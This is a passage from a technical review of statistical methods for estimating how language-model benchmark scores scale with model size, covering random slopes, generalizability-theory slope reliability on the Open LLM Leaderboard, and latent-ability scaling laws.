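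A simpler explanation for the negative model effect may be that GPT-4.5's compute was overestimated. OpenAI has not published the model's size or token count, and the study uses an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts its compute at 10^27.6 operations. If the true figure were ten times lower and the slope stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from +2.9 to +2.1 and the model effect would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. An overestimate would therefore inflate the scaling effect and make the model look unusually inefficient.

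Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain and repeat the analysis without the 16 models that rely on them. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, with a score of 73.2 per cent and compute of 10^25.8. Its score is 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds, and compute accounts for 1.5 of that in the regression. The main conclusion about the frontier therefore does not depend on the closed models, but it still depends on the slope, which for large models is 0.467 in their table, not 0.789.

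Compute matters less when comparing models with similar scores. From Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B, the fall in recorded compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.8, which together offset that drop. Pruning accounts for an unknown part of the 0.8.

### Random slopes

Everything so far has assumed one slope for all families, which the difference between 1.096 and 0.467 makes hard to believe. A random-slope model lets the effect of size vary:

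score_ij = a + (b + v_j) × x_ij + u_j + e_ij

Now b is the average slope and b + v_j is the slope for family j. The variance of v_j measures how much the slope varies between families. Hardy and colleagues use a variance of this kind to calculate slope reliability.

The model does not simply fit a separate line to each family. It pulls each family's slope towards the average, and it pulls hardest where the family has little evidence of its own. For a family whose log sizes have a sum of squares S around their mean, the weight on its own slope is approximately

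weight = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e² / S)

Suppose the slopes have a variance of 16 and the residual variance is 4. A family with one model at 1 billion parameters and one at 10 billion has S = 0.5, so the weight on its own slope is 16 / (16 + 8), or two thirds. If that slope is 30 and the average is 15, the estimate is 25. Adding a third model at 100 billion parameters would raise S to 2 and the weight to 0.89, so if the family's slope were still 30, the estimate would be 28.3. Pulling the slopes of small families more strongly toward the average makes it less likely that an odd result from two models is mistaken for a real difference in how that family scales.

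*Fixed and Random Effects Models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2018) found in simulations that omitting random slopes can produce standard errors that are too small, making results look too certain. Wrongly assuming that random intercepts were normally distributed caused only modest bias.

Random slopes do not prevent confounding, however. Unless the regression includes the family's average size, b can still pick up differences in quality between families, just as with random intercepts. Recipe differences within a family also show up as differences in scaling. The distilled toy family, with its slope of 11, would appear to gain less from size.

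Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, provide a current example. Their benchmark has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They wanted to know whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. To keep missing local knowledge out of the comparison, they used only questions whose answers do not depend on the region, such as mathematics. They also left out closed models, whose parameter counts are not public. Their regression is

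log-odds of a correct answer = a + u_family + u_language + u_question + (b + v_family) × log P + c × L + d × L × log P

where P is the number of active parameters, and L is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The average slope b is 0.430, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.138 to 0.727. Dropping the question intercepts lowers it to 0.336, with an interval from 0.062 to 0.619. The accuracies they report fit natural logarithms, in which case 0.430 corresponds to 0.99 per tenfold increase in parameters and multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The interval runs from 0.32 to 1.67 on that scale, so even the average slope is uncertain by a factor of five.

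They also give a slope for each family. The last column converts these to a tenfold increase.

| Family | Models | Sizes (billions) | Published slope | Slope per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 8, 70 | 0.079 | 0.18 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 8, 32 | 0.284 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.6 to 32 | 0.315 | 0.73 |
| Llama | 2 | 8, 70 | 0.340 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 2 | 7, 24 | 0.415 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.27 to 27 | 0.567 | 1.31 |

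The steepest slope is seven times the flattest, even after the mixed-effects model has pulled the slopes toward each other. Four of the six families have only two models, so one weak or strong release can decide the result. The flattest slope belongs to Apertus, a Swiss family whose 70-billion-parameter model beats its 8-billion-parameter one by only 1.7 percentage points on these questions, both in English and in the original languages. Romanou and colleagues list the larger Apertus model, but not the smaller, among those they ran with reasoning mode on. If the scores in the regression also reflect that difference, a family intercept cannot remove it.

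The families also mix model generations. The Gemma group includes Gemma 7B, which is from an earlier generation than Gemma 3, and the Qwen group includes a 7-billion-parameter model, a size that Qwen3 does not have. One intercept therefore covers several recipes. This probably has little effect on the slopes here because both older models are near the middle of their group's size range, but an older model at either end would affect them much more.

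The regression has no term for a family's average size, so the average slope mixes comparisons within and between families. Apertus models score low for their size and have a geometric mean size of 24 billion parameters, compared with under 4 billion for Gemma. This would pull the average slope down. Adding each family's mean size to the regression would show by how much, though not very precisely with only six families.

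This matters less for Romanou and colleagues' question of whether larger models narrow the gap between languages. At the average model size, the odds of a correct answer are about 31 per cent lower in the original language than in English. The coefficient d would be positive if larger models narrowed this gap, and its estimate is 0.079, with an interval from −0.214 to 0.447. Every model answers the same questions in both versions, so the effect of a recipe that helps equally in both cancels out of the comparison. The effect of adding multilingual text to the recipe does not cancel, and the regression allows overall accuracy to vary by family but not the gap between languages. By Bell and colleagues' argument, the interval for d may therefore be too narrow. It already includes zero, so a wider one would only strengthen the finding that there is no reliable evidence of the gap narrowing.

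## How reliable one average slope is across a leaderboard

Romanou and colleagues estimated slopes for model families that differed by a factor of seven. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the slope can also differ between benchmarks, submitters and tuning methods. Anyone who applies an average of these slopes to a new benchmark or developer needs to know how far a single slope is likely to be from that average.

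Hardy and colleagues measured this for the whole leaderboard with a method from generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to find out whether a result would hold under other conditions.

### Generalizability theory

Suppose a student's essay gets 4 points out of 5. The grade might have been different with another examiner or another topic. Classical test theory puts all such influences into one error term, while generalizability theory gives each its own, as NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Researchers call the sources of variation facets. They first estimate how much each facet, and each combination of facets, adds to the variance of the scores. They can then predict the reliability of a different design, such as one with three examiners instead of one. In its simplest form,

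reliability = variance that carries over / (variance that carries over + variance that does not)

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three language models grading 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model grades every request five times with each of four versions of the instructions. Differences between the requests contribute a variance of 1.089, differences in how the requests rank across models and instructions contribute 0.278, and differences between repeated runs contribute 0.108.

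If the analyst cares only about one model with one set of instructions, the 0.278 carries over from run to run, and the reliability is (1.089 + 0.278) / 1.475 = 0.93. If the same grades should also hold for other models and instructions, only the 1.089 carries over, and their reliability is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

A facet is random if the analyst wants to generalise beyond the cases in the data, and fixed if those cases are the only ones of interest. This choice can greatly change the estimated reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks in which models work through scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. On the same data, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models,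 which should hold whatever the scaffold.

### Four sources of variation in leaderboard scores

Hardy and colleagues treated each model's score on each benchmark as one observation, which gives about 25,700 observations for 4,281 models. They sorted these by four facets:

- Architecture is the base architecture and its generation, with 119 categories.
- Benchmark is one of the leaderboard's six tests.
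- Contributor is the label described earlier, based on account and model availability, with 878 categories.
- Deployment combines the type of tuning, the use of a chat template, merging, mixture of experts and numerical precision, with 61 categories.

Their first regression leaves out model size. It has a random intercept for every category and for every combination of two or three facets. The residual contains the rest, including the combination of all four facets.

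| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 150.0 | 43.0% |
| Contributor | 29.9 | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 14.5 | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 6.6 | 1.9% |
| Combinations of two facets | 55.8 | 16.0% |
| Combinations of three facets | 38.9 | 11.2% |
| Residual | 52.0 | 15.0% |

The benchmark share of the variance mainly reflects differences in test difficulty, which don't affect the ranking of models scored on the same tests. Contributors account for about 15 per cent of the remaining variance and architecture for about 7 per cent. The contributor effect has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a contributor's models typically score 5 or 6 points above or below what would be expected from their other categories.

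Who submitted a model therefore predicts its score better than its architecture does. This is a reason to worry about confounding, but the slope is biased only if better contributors also tend to submit larger or smaller models.

The shares of variance also depend on which tests a leaderboard uses. *DEPART* (2026) reports a similar analysis of multilingual benchmarks. On its language-understanding tests, model identity accounts for 66.7 per cent of the variance, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. On its reasoning tests, the combination of model and benchmark is the largest reported component, at 46.3 per cent, so different models do well on different tests.

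### How much the slope varies

Hardy and colleagues then added model size:

s_i = μ + β × x_i + Σ (u_S + v_S × x_i) + ε_i

Here s_i is one model's score on one benchmark, x_i is the base-10 logarithm of the model's parameter count in billions, and β is the average slope. The sum runs over 14 terms, which are the four facets and their combinations. For each term S, the observation's category has its own intercept u_S and its own departure v_S from the average slope. The slope for a model on a particular benchmark is therefore β plus 14 departures.

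They compare the average slope with the variances of these departures:

signal-to-noise ratio = β² / (sum of the 14 slope variances)

slope reliability = β² / (β² + sum of the 14 slope variances)

The ratio is 1.12, so the reliability is 1.12 / 2.12 = 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes is 94 per cent of the average slope. If the two were equal, the reliability would be 0.5. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a single average scaling law would be misleading for this leaderboard.

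We can convert these ratios back into points using their published variances. The benchmark slope variance is 32.09, or 30 per cent of the total, so the total is about 107. Adding the individual terms gives about 106. Multiplying 106 by 1.12 and taking the square root gives an average slope of about 10.9 points per tenfold increase in size.

| Source of differences in slope | Slope variance | Share of slope variance | Standard deviation, in points |
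|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 32.1 | 30% | 5.7 |
| Contributor | 17.8 | 17% | 4.2 |
| Architecture | 14.1 | 13% | 3.7 |
| Deployment | 3.3 | 3% | 1.8 |
| All combinations | about 39 | 37% | 6.2 |
| Total | about 106 | 100% | 10.3 |

If the slopes follow a normal distribution, as the regression assumes, about two thirds of them lie between 1 and 21 points per tenfold increase, and about one in seven is negative. Each slope is for a single benchmark and a single combination of contributor, architecture and deployment, so these slopes vary more than those of whole model families on the leaderboard average.

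Some of the variation in slope between benchmarks probably comes from the floor effects described earlier and from IFEval's sensitivity to tuning, so different slopes don't necessarily mean that size affects the underlying abilities differently.

The figure of 0.53 applies when the benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment are all new. Other uses of the average slope need different figures, and *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* makes the same point about generalizability coefficients in general. The table gives four versions, calculated from the same variances. The third treats the six benchmarks as fixed and averages over them, so the variance of any combination that involves a benchmark is divided by six.

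| Use of the average slope | Slope variance that counts as error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment | 106 | 0.53 |
| The same, leaving out the benchmark main effect | 74 | 0.62 |
| The average of the same six benchmarks, with everything else new | 55 | 0.69 |
| A new benchmark, averaged over many contributors, architectures and deployments | 32 | 0.79 |

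For predicting the leaderboard average of a new developer's models, 0.69 is the most relevant figure. It implies a standard deviation of about 7 points around the average slope of 11, which is still large. Differences between benchmarks are the largest single source of unreliability, but removing them leaves most of the variation.

Hardy and colleagues define a second coefficient, which replaces the variance between slopes with the squared standard error of the average slope. It describes how precisely the data determine the average, so it can approach 1 in a large enough dataset even if the individual slopes differ widely. Slope reliability does not improve in this way, because more data would make the estimate of the slopes' spread more accurate without reducing the spread.

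### Three shares of variance linked to size

The study also reports that the share of variation in scores linked to size is 0.135, 0.26 or 0.402, depending on what is counted.

| Share | What counts as linked to size | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | The average slope | The average slope, all intercepts and the residual |
| 0.26 | The average slope | The same, without differences in benchmark difficulty |
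| 0.402 | The average slope and all departures from it | All the variance in the regression |

The second is the most useful for comparing models tested on the same benchmarks. It means that a prediction from size alone, using the average slope, accounts for about a quarter of the variance that remains after controlling for benchmark difficulty.

The third is the basis for the statement that about 40 per cent of all observed variation is linked to model size. It includes the differences between slopes, which make the average slope unreliable. If every slope equalled the average and nothing else changed, the reliability would rise to 1, but the share linked to size would fall from 0.402 to 0.135.

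The 0.402 also depends on the unit of size. Because Hardy and colleagues measure size in billions of parameters, x is zero for a model with 1 billion. The formula for the variance due to differing slopes is

(variance of x + squared mean of x) × (sum of the slope variances)

The three published shares imply that x has a mean of about 0.82 (6.6 billion parameters) and a variance of about 0.25. With these values, 0.09 of the 0.402 comes from the average slope, 0.08 from differences in slope across the range of sizes, and 0.23 from the squared mean.

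The last part describes differences in level at a typical size. For example, a contributor whose slope is 10 points steeper than average gains 8 points at the average log size because the regression measures the slope's effect from 1 billion parameters. Measuring from the average log size instead, with the same total variance, would reduce the share linked to size to about 0.18. The 0.402 is therefore weak support for Hardy and colleagues' remark that "size is nearly all you need" when noise dominates.

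### A biased slope can be perfectly reliable

Slope reliability measures how closely the groups' slopes agree, so it can be high even when every slope has the same bias. Suppose a tenfold increase in size by itself adds 15 points, but every developer also gives its larger models a better recipe, which adds another 6 points per tenfold increase. Every group then has a slope of 21. The slope variance is zero and the reliability is 1, although the average slope overstates the effect of size by 6 points.

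A bias shared by all the slopes can even raise the reliability. The usual generalizability coefficient has a variance in its numerator, such as the variance between students (*Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*). Slope reliability has the squared average slope there instead, so anything that makes the average steeper increases it. If the slopes average 15 with a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 0.69. Adding 6 points of bias to every slope raises it to 0.82, and subtracting 6 lowers it to 0.45.

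Kishore's simulation has a similar problem. The artificial graders reward long answers more than the human graders do, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. With four versions of the instructions and three models, the grades have a reliability of 0.93 and agree well with human grades. Neither the reliability nor the agreement reveals the bias, because all the artificial graders share it. Kishore finds it only by regressing the difference between the artificial and human grades on length. The equivalent for a leaderboard would be a comparison with models whose recipes do not vary with size.

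Reliability can be low even if size has the same effect for every developer, because recipes may change differently as models get larger. Suppose the true slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in model size, but recipe changes add 10 points to the slope for half of the developers and subtract 10 for the other half. The observed slopes are 25 and 5. Their average is correct, but the reliability is only 0.69. This could happen in practice, since training tokens rose with model size in Gemma 3 but not in Qwen3. The 0.53 therefore reflects both real differences in the effect of size and differences in how recipes change with size.

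The regression also assumes that the group effects are unrelated to model size. If they are related, the average slope of 10.9 can partly reflect differences in quality between contributors, as with the random intercepts discussed earlier.

### The effect of fixing the correlation at zero

Hardy and colleagues required each group's intercept and slope to be uncorrelated, to keep a complicated regression stable. This fixes how the differences between groups change with size. For contributors, the intercept variance is 5.35 and the slope variance is 17.75, so the variance between contributors at a given size is

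5.35 + 17.75 × x²

| Model size | x | Standard deviation between contributors, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −1 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 2.3 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 4.8 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 8.7 |

The regression requires the differences between contributors to be smallest at 1 billion parameters and equally large at 100 million and 10 billion. This is hard to believe, because very small models tend to score near the floor on most of these tests, whoever made them. Hardy and colleagues infer from the contributor slope variance that the gap between contributors widens as models grow. That may well be true, but above 1 billion parameters this regression would show a widening gap whenever the slope variance was greater than zero.

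If the correlations were free, changing the unit of size would not affect the slopes. With the correlations fixed at zero, measuring size in millions would move the narrowest point to 1 million parameters and could change the estimated slope variances and therefore the reliability.

Hardy and colleagues also fit a version with free correlations. In that version, the slope variance rose from 17.75 to 38.53 for contributor, and from 7.42 to 19.06 for the combination of contributor, architecture and deployment. Excluding architecture and its combination with contributor, the slope variances add up to 85.5 in the main version and 123.6 in the version with free correlations. If the average slope stayed near 10.9, the larger total would put the reliability below 0.5.

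However, the free version was singular, meaning that some variance was estimated at zero or some correlation at exactly 1 or −1. This usually happens when a regression has more terms than the data can support. Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the simpler version, although its intercept variance for deployment is also 0.00. Neither version gives a firm value for reliability.

### Sparse combinations and six benchmarks

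Every model has scores on all six benchmarks, so each benchmark appears with every combination of the other facets found in the data. Those other facets rarely overlap with each other, because 119 architectures, 878 contributors and 61 deployments allow about 6.4 million combinations, and 4,281 models can fill at most 0.07 per cent of them. The average contributor category contains about 5 models, many of which may be nearly the same size.

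If someone uploads only fine-tunes of one architecture, and the larger ones do unusually well, the steep slope could come from the contributor, the architecture or the combination. The regression can separate these only if other people used the same architecture or the same person used other architectures. Hardy, Azam and colleagues had a similar problem with scaffolds, and warn that statistical assumptions can produce estimates for disconnected parts of a dataset but cannot supply the missing evidence. The separate shares of slope variance, 17 per cent for contributors and 13 per cent for architecture, are therefore less certain than their combined share. Hardy and colleagues say they interpret the more complex combinations only descriptively.

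The benchmark facet has a different weakness, its small sample of six benchmarks. Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981) lists sampling variability among the problems of estimating variances like these. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between three models is estimated at 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.251 for the ranking of five models over four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

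Hardy and colleagues give no interval for the 0.53, but we can roughly estimate the uncertainty that comes from using only six benchmarks. Even if each benchmark's slope were known exactly, six normally distributed slopes with a variance of 32.09 would give a 95 per cent interval of about 12.5 to 193 for the true variance. With the average slope and all other variances unchanged, the reliability would then lie between 0.31 and 0.58. The average slope is also uncertain, since variation between the six benchmarks alone gives it a standard error of at least 2.3 points.

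### Robustness checks

Hardy and colleagues tested whether the variance shares depend on how they grouped the models by repeating the analysis with finer and coarser categories. These regressions contain only the four main facets. The number of categories is in brackets.

| Facet | Finest | Main categories | Coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 11.0% (1,120) | 10.1% (119) | 9.2% (54) |
| Benchmark | 46.4% (6) | 47.2% (6) | 46.8% (6) |
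| Contributor | 15.8% (1,163) | 13.8% (878) | 13.8% (714) |
| Deployment | 2.3% (74) | 3.8% (61) | 3.5% (7) |

The order is the same each time. The contributor and architecture shares are larger here than in the full analysis, presumably because they include variance that the full analysis assigns to the combinations. The coarsest contributor category, which uses only the account and ignores whether models are still available, also has a share of 13.8 per cent, so the availability flags do not seem to explain why contributors matter more than architecture.

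Hardy and colleagues also fitted the full set of intercepts with Bayesian methods, which gave 95 per cent intervals for the variance shares of 3 to 13 per cent for contributors and 2 to 10 per cent for architecture. Contributors have the larger share in every version, but the intervals overlap so much that the size of the difference is uncertain. The interval for benchmarks is wider, from 25 to 79 per cent. Both checks use regressions without model size, so they support the variance shares but not the slope reliability.

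Hardy and colleagues warn that their estimates "should not be interpreted causally". They note that the quality of the metadata is unknown and that models on the leaderboard are not representative of all language models. A contributor with a steep slope may have used better data for its larger models, tuned them more carefully, or uploaded only the large ones that worked.

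## Scaling of latent abilities and family efficiency

Scores rise more steeply with model size on some benchmarks than on others, and floor and ceiling effects can produce these differences even if size improves the same ability in each case. Several groups have therefore used all the scores to infer a few latent abilities, meaning abilities that are not observed directly, and estimated how size affects those.

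This approach also needs fewer coefficients. With 30 families and 12 benchmarks, a separate intercept and slope for each family-benchmark pair would take 720 coefficients, but most families have only a few models. Fewer coefficients are enough only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, which they largely do.

### Families with their own slopes and intercepts

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using nearly 100 public models. Their main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families. They summarised the benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most between models. The first sum accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The first gives weight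 to every benchmark and resembles general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Their scaling law has three parts:

benchmark score ≈ γ · S

S ≈ ν_f + θ_f × log(C)

log-odds of success on a new task ≈ α + β · S

S is a model's list of three abilities, C is its training compute, f is its family, and a dot means a weighted sum. Only the second line depends on the family. The intercept ν_f sets the family's level of ability, and θ_f sets how much that ability rises with more compute. Ruan and colleagues describe the two together as a family's efficiency in converting compute into capabilities.

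They also express each model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to reach it. This resembles the compute multipliers of Mertens and colleagues, but the multiplier between two families is constant only if their slopes are equal. Suppose two families have equal ability at 10^22 operations, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 unit of ability in the first family and 1.5 in the second. A model from the second family trained with 10^23 operations then matches a model from the first trained with 3.2 times as much compute, and at 10^24 operations the multiplier rises to 10.

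Ruan and colleagues support the second equation by showing that the first ability rises in a nearly straight line with log compute inside each family, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than the high R² suggests, because a family usually has only three to five sizes. With three models evenly spaced in log compute, R² stays above 0.9 even if the ability rises 3.7 times as much between the first and second models as between the second and third. A straight line would also appear if the recipe improved steadily with compute.

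Their held-out tests are more demanding. They fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and used it to predict how the other 30 would perform on tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had seen performance jump at a certain scale. Predictions from the abilities had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from compute or parameter count. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

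However, these tests check the third equation, not the second. Ruan and colleagues calculated the held-out models' abilities from those models' own benchmark scores, so they could predict one score from others without knowing the models' training compute.

### One set of slopes and a free intercept for each family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict a large model's scores before anyone had trained it. A family with only one released model cannot supply its own slope, so they gave all families the same slopes and let only the intercepts differ. For ability k in family f,

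ability_k = α_fk + β_k1 × log s + β_k2 × log t + β_k3 × log s × log t

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The abilities determine the score on each benchmark through an S-shaped curve like the one Kearns fitted, with c again the guess rate:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(λ · ability + b)))

The weights λ, called loadings, set how much each ability matters for that benchmark. A more flexible version uses a small neural network to learn the shape of the curve. With three abilities, the simpler version has 147 coefficients for 30 families and 12 benchmarks.

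The ability equation comes from economics, where it relates a firm's output to its inputs and the intercept measures the firm's efficiency. Because each model family has its own unconstrained intercept, the equation works much like a fixed-effects regression and removes recipe differences between families but not within them.

Entering size and tokens separately also clarifies which effect the slopes measure. Leaving aside the product term, β_k1 is the fixed-data effect on ability k, and β_k1 + β_k2 is the proportional-data effect. But the data may do little to separate the effect of size from that of tokens. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, the family's intercept absorbs the effect of tokens. If the developer raises tokens with size, the two effects are hard to tell apart within that family. The estimate therefore depends on comparing families of both kinds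 and assuming that size has the same effect in each.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on one family at a time, holding out all but its smallest model and predicting the scores of the others. They also removed the chat versions from the fitting data when testing a base family, and the base versions when testing a chat family. They compared the method's mean absolute error, in percentage points, with that of several simpler methods, including a single compute line for all families and a version with family intercepts but no shared abilities. The method's error was often lower than that of the simpler methods. It was similar to or lower than the error of a version that modelled each benchmark separately by size and tokens, which suggests that a few shared abilities are enough to describe the 12 benchmarks.

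They repeated the test with each family's two smallest models included in the fit, enough to estimate a separate slope for each family, and got similar results. This does not show that the slopes are equal, because a slope estimated from two neighbouring models is so imprecise that a shared slope can predict better even when the true slopes differ.

### Family intercepts as random draws

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, keeps the ability equation but treats the family intercepts as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The researchers fitted this version to 285 models in 170 families, using benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and counting base and chat versions as separate families. They chose four abilities because adding more did little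 to improve a standard measure that weighs fit against the number of coefficients. To give each ability a clear meaning, they tied it to one benchmark that they assume measures only that ability.

They scale the abilities so that the family intercepts have a standard deviation of 1. Their published regressions use the natural logarithms of parameters in billions and tokens in trillions, so we can convert each slope to the change in ability per tenfold increase in parameters or tokens. Standard errors are in brackets.

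| Ability | Benchmark that defines it | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH Level 5 | 0.99 (0.12) | 1.78 (0.20) |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.75 (0.20) |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 1.93 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.18) |
| Logic and language | BBH | 1.51 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.35) |

In HellaSwag, models complete descriptions of everyday scenes. The gains from parameters are for models trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the gains from tokens are for models with 1 billion parameters. The product term matters most for instruction following, where the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters rises from 0.44 at 1 trillion tokens to 1.25 at 10 trillion.

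By this estimate, a tenfold increase in size improves mathematics about as much as moving from an average family to one that is a standard deviation better. Mathematics depends more on tokens than on size, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depends mainly on size and only slightly on tokens. Their reasoning ability includes mathematics but also draws on BBH and GPQA, so the contrast suggests that the split between size and tokens depends on how the analyst defines an ability.

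Cai and colleagues also calculate the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens for each ability. At 6.4 × 10^22 operations, the calculated optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for logic and language. These token counts are the upper and lower limits of the range they allowed. When the product term in their formula is close to zero, as much of the budget as possible goes to whichever input has the larger coefficient, however small the difference. For logic and language, the difference is about as large as its standard error, assuming the two coefficients' errors are independent, so the result could easily reverse.

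Random intercepts also bring back the confounding between families that free intercepts remove. The risk is considerable here because families average only 1.7 models each. Many must therefore have a single model, which can contribute to the slope estimates only through comparisons with other families. Adding each family's average log size and average log token count as predictors, following Mundlak, would test for this confounding.

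The standard errors may also be too small because the ability equation has no term for an individual model, so two models with the same family, size and token count must have the same abilities. The Qwen Team's update of its 4-billion-parameter chat model raised its MMLU-Pro score by 11.6 points with no change in size. Better post-training may raise many scores at once, but the framework would treat those gains as independent random errors on each benchmark.

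Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to smaller members of several families, then tested its predictions on larger ones, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B. Nearly all the 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the actual scores. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, and most of their width came from the scatter of individual scores, not from uncertainty about the coefficients. Allowing for this scatter makes the intervals useful for forecasting scores, but it also means they can contain the actual score even if the estimated slope is somewhat wrong.

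### A general ability and six specific ones

Hardy and colleagues start from models' answers to individual questions instead of their benchmark scores. In their latent regression, each answer depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to the benchmark:

log-odds of a correct answer = a_0 × general + a_k × specific_k − difficulty

The numbers a_0 and a_k measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. Each of the seven abilities then has its own regression on size:

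ability = intercept + β × log10(N) + deployment terms + contributor effect + residual

This regression has a residual for each model, which the previous two methods lack. But it omits token count and groups models by contributor instead of family, so its slope includes the benefit of any extra text that developers train their larger models on. The six benchmarks have over 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues fitted the regression to 500 small random sets of questions. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

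| Ability | Size slope | Published reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

With a general slope of 1.05, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.9 on a question with a_0 equal to 1. The slope for MMLU-Pro shows that larger models gain more on this test than their general ability predicts, perhaps because they store more facts.

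The near-zero slopes for BBH and GPQA show only that size adds little on these tests beyond the gain in general ability. General ability also affects the answers on both, so larger models can still improve on them considerably. The slopes therefore don't support Hardy and colleagues' conclusion that increasing size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning.

The strong slope for general ability is also less surprising than it looks, because general ability captures whatever makes some models better than others on all six tests, and these models vary widely in size. A good data mixture would also raise scores on all six tests, so its effect would count as general ability too. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis tends to overstate the general factor in human test data, and that nobody has studied whether it does so for language models.

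Contributors account for 3.0 per cent of the variance in the inferred abilities after the regression adjusts for size and deployment. Their share was 8.6 per cent in the earlier analysis of scores, which did not adjust for size. The lower figure may understate the effect of provenance, because the contributor effects are random intercepts and the size slope can absorb part of them.

Hardy and colleagues also plot the inferred abilities against size, and the relationship looks stronger when they use abilities from the full regression than when they infer them from the answers alone. They attribute the difference to the removal of noise, but some of it may come from the method. A regression that uses size to help estimate a model's ability pulls the estimate towards the value that size predicts, especially when there are few questions.

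### Two different reliabilities

In their abstract, Hardy and colleagues contrast the reliability of 0.97 for the general ability's slope with the 0.53 they found for benchmark scores. Both figures are calculated as β²/(β² + τ²), where τ² is a variance.

The 0.53 and the 0.97 differ in what τ² measures. For the 0.53, it is the variance of the slope across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment choices. For the 0.97, the appendix gives two conflicting accounts. One passage defines τ² as the variance of the slope between contributors, but the formula for it uses the variance of the estimated slope across the random sets of questions, minus the part due to estimation error. The code printed in the appendix is consistent with the formula, because it gives each contributor an intercept but no slope of its own, and so cannot estimate how much slopes vary between contributors.

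The 0.97 therefore means that different questions would give much the same slope for the same 4,281 models. The standard deviation across sets of questions is about 18 per cent of the slope, so the finding does not depend on a few unusual questions. A forecaster cannot infer from the 0.97 whether another developer's models would have the same slope. The 0.53 is more directly relevant to that question, and the corresponding standard deviation is 94 per cent of the slope.

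A footnote partly acknowledges this, calling the two figures "conceptually similar but not directly exchangeable". But it attributes the 0.97 to stability after controlling for noise and doesn't mention that the variance comes from resampling questions.

Removing differences between benchmarks would not be enough to close the gap. Dropping every slope variance that involves a benchmark from the earlier analysis raises the reliability only from 0.53 to 0.70. An inferred ability may still scale more consistently than a score, since it is less affected by floors and ceilings. To test this, Hardy and colleagues could give contributors their own slopes in the latent regression and calculate the reliability from the variance of those slopes.

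The same calculation makes the MMLU-Pro result look less secure. A reliability of 0.57 means that its specific slope has a standard deviation of 87 per cent across sets of questions. The average slope of 0.52 may be precise, but the gain that larger models show beyond their general ability depends heavily on which MMLU-Pro questions they answer.

### Recipe differences carry over into abilities

Hardy and colleagues prove that regressing an ability on size corrects for differences in how benchmarks measure it. They suppose that

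score = λ × ability + error

where the error is unrelated to size. If ability rises by β for each tenfold increase in size, the score rises by λ × β. Two benchmarks with different values of λ therefore have different slopes, although they measure the same gain in ability. Regressing the ability itself recovers β.

The proof does not account for training recipes. If g now denotes the effect of recipe quality on ability, the omitted-variable formula gives a slope of β + g × k for ability and λ × (β + g × k) for the score.

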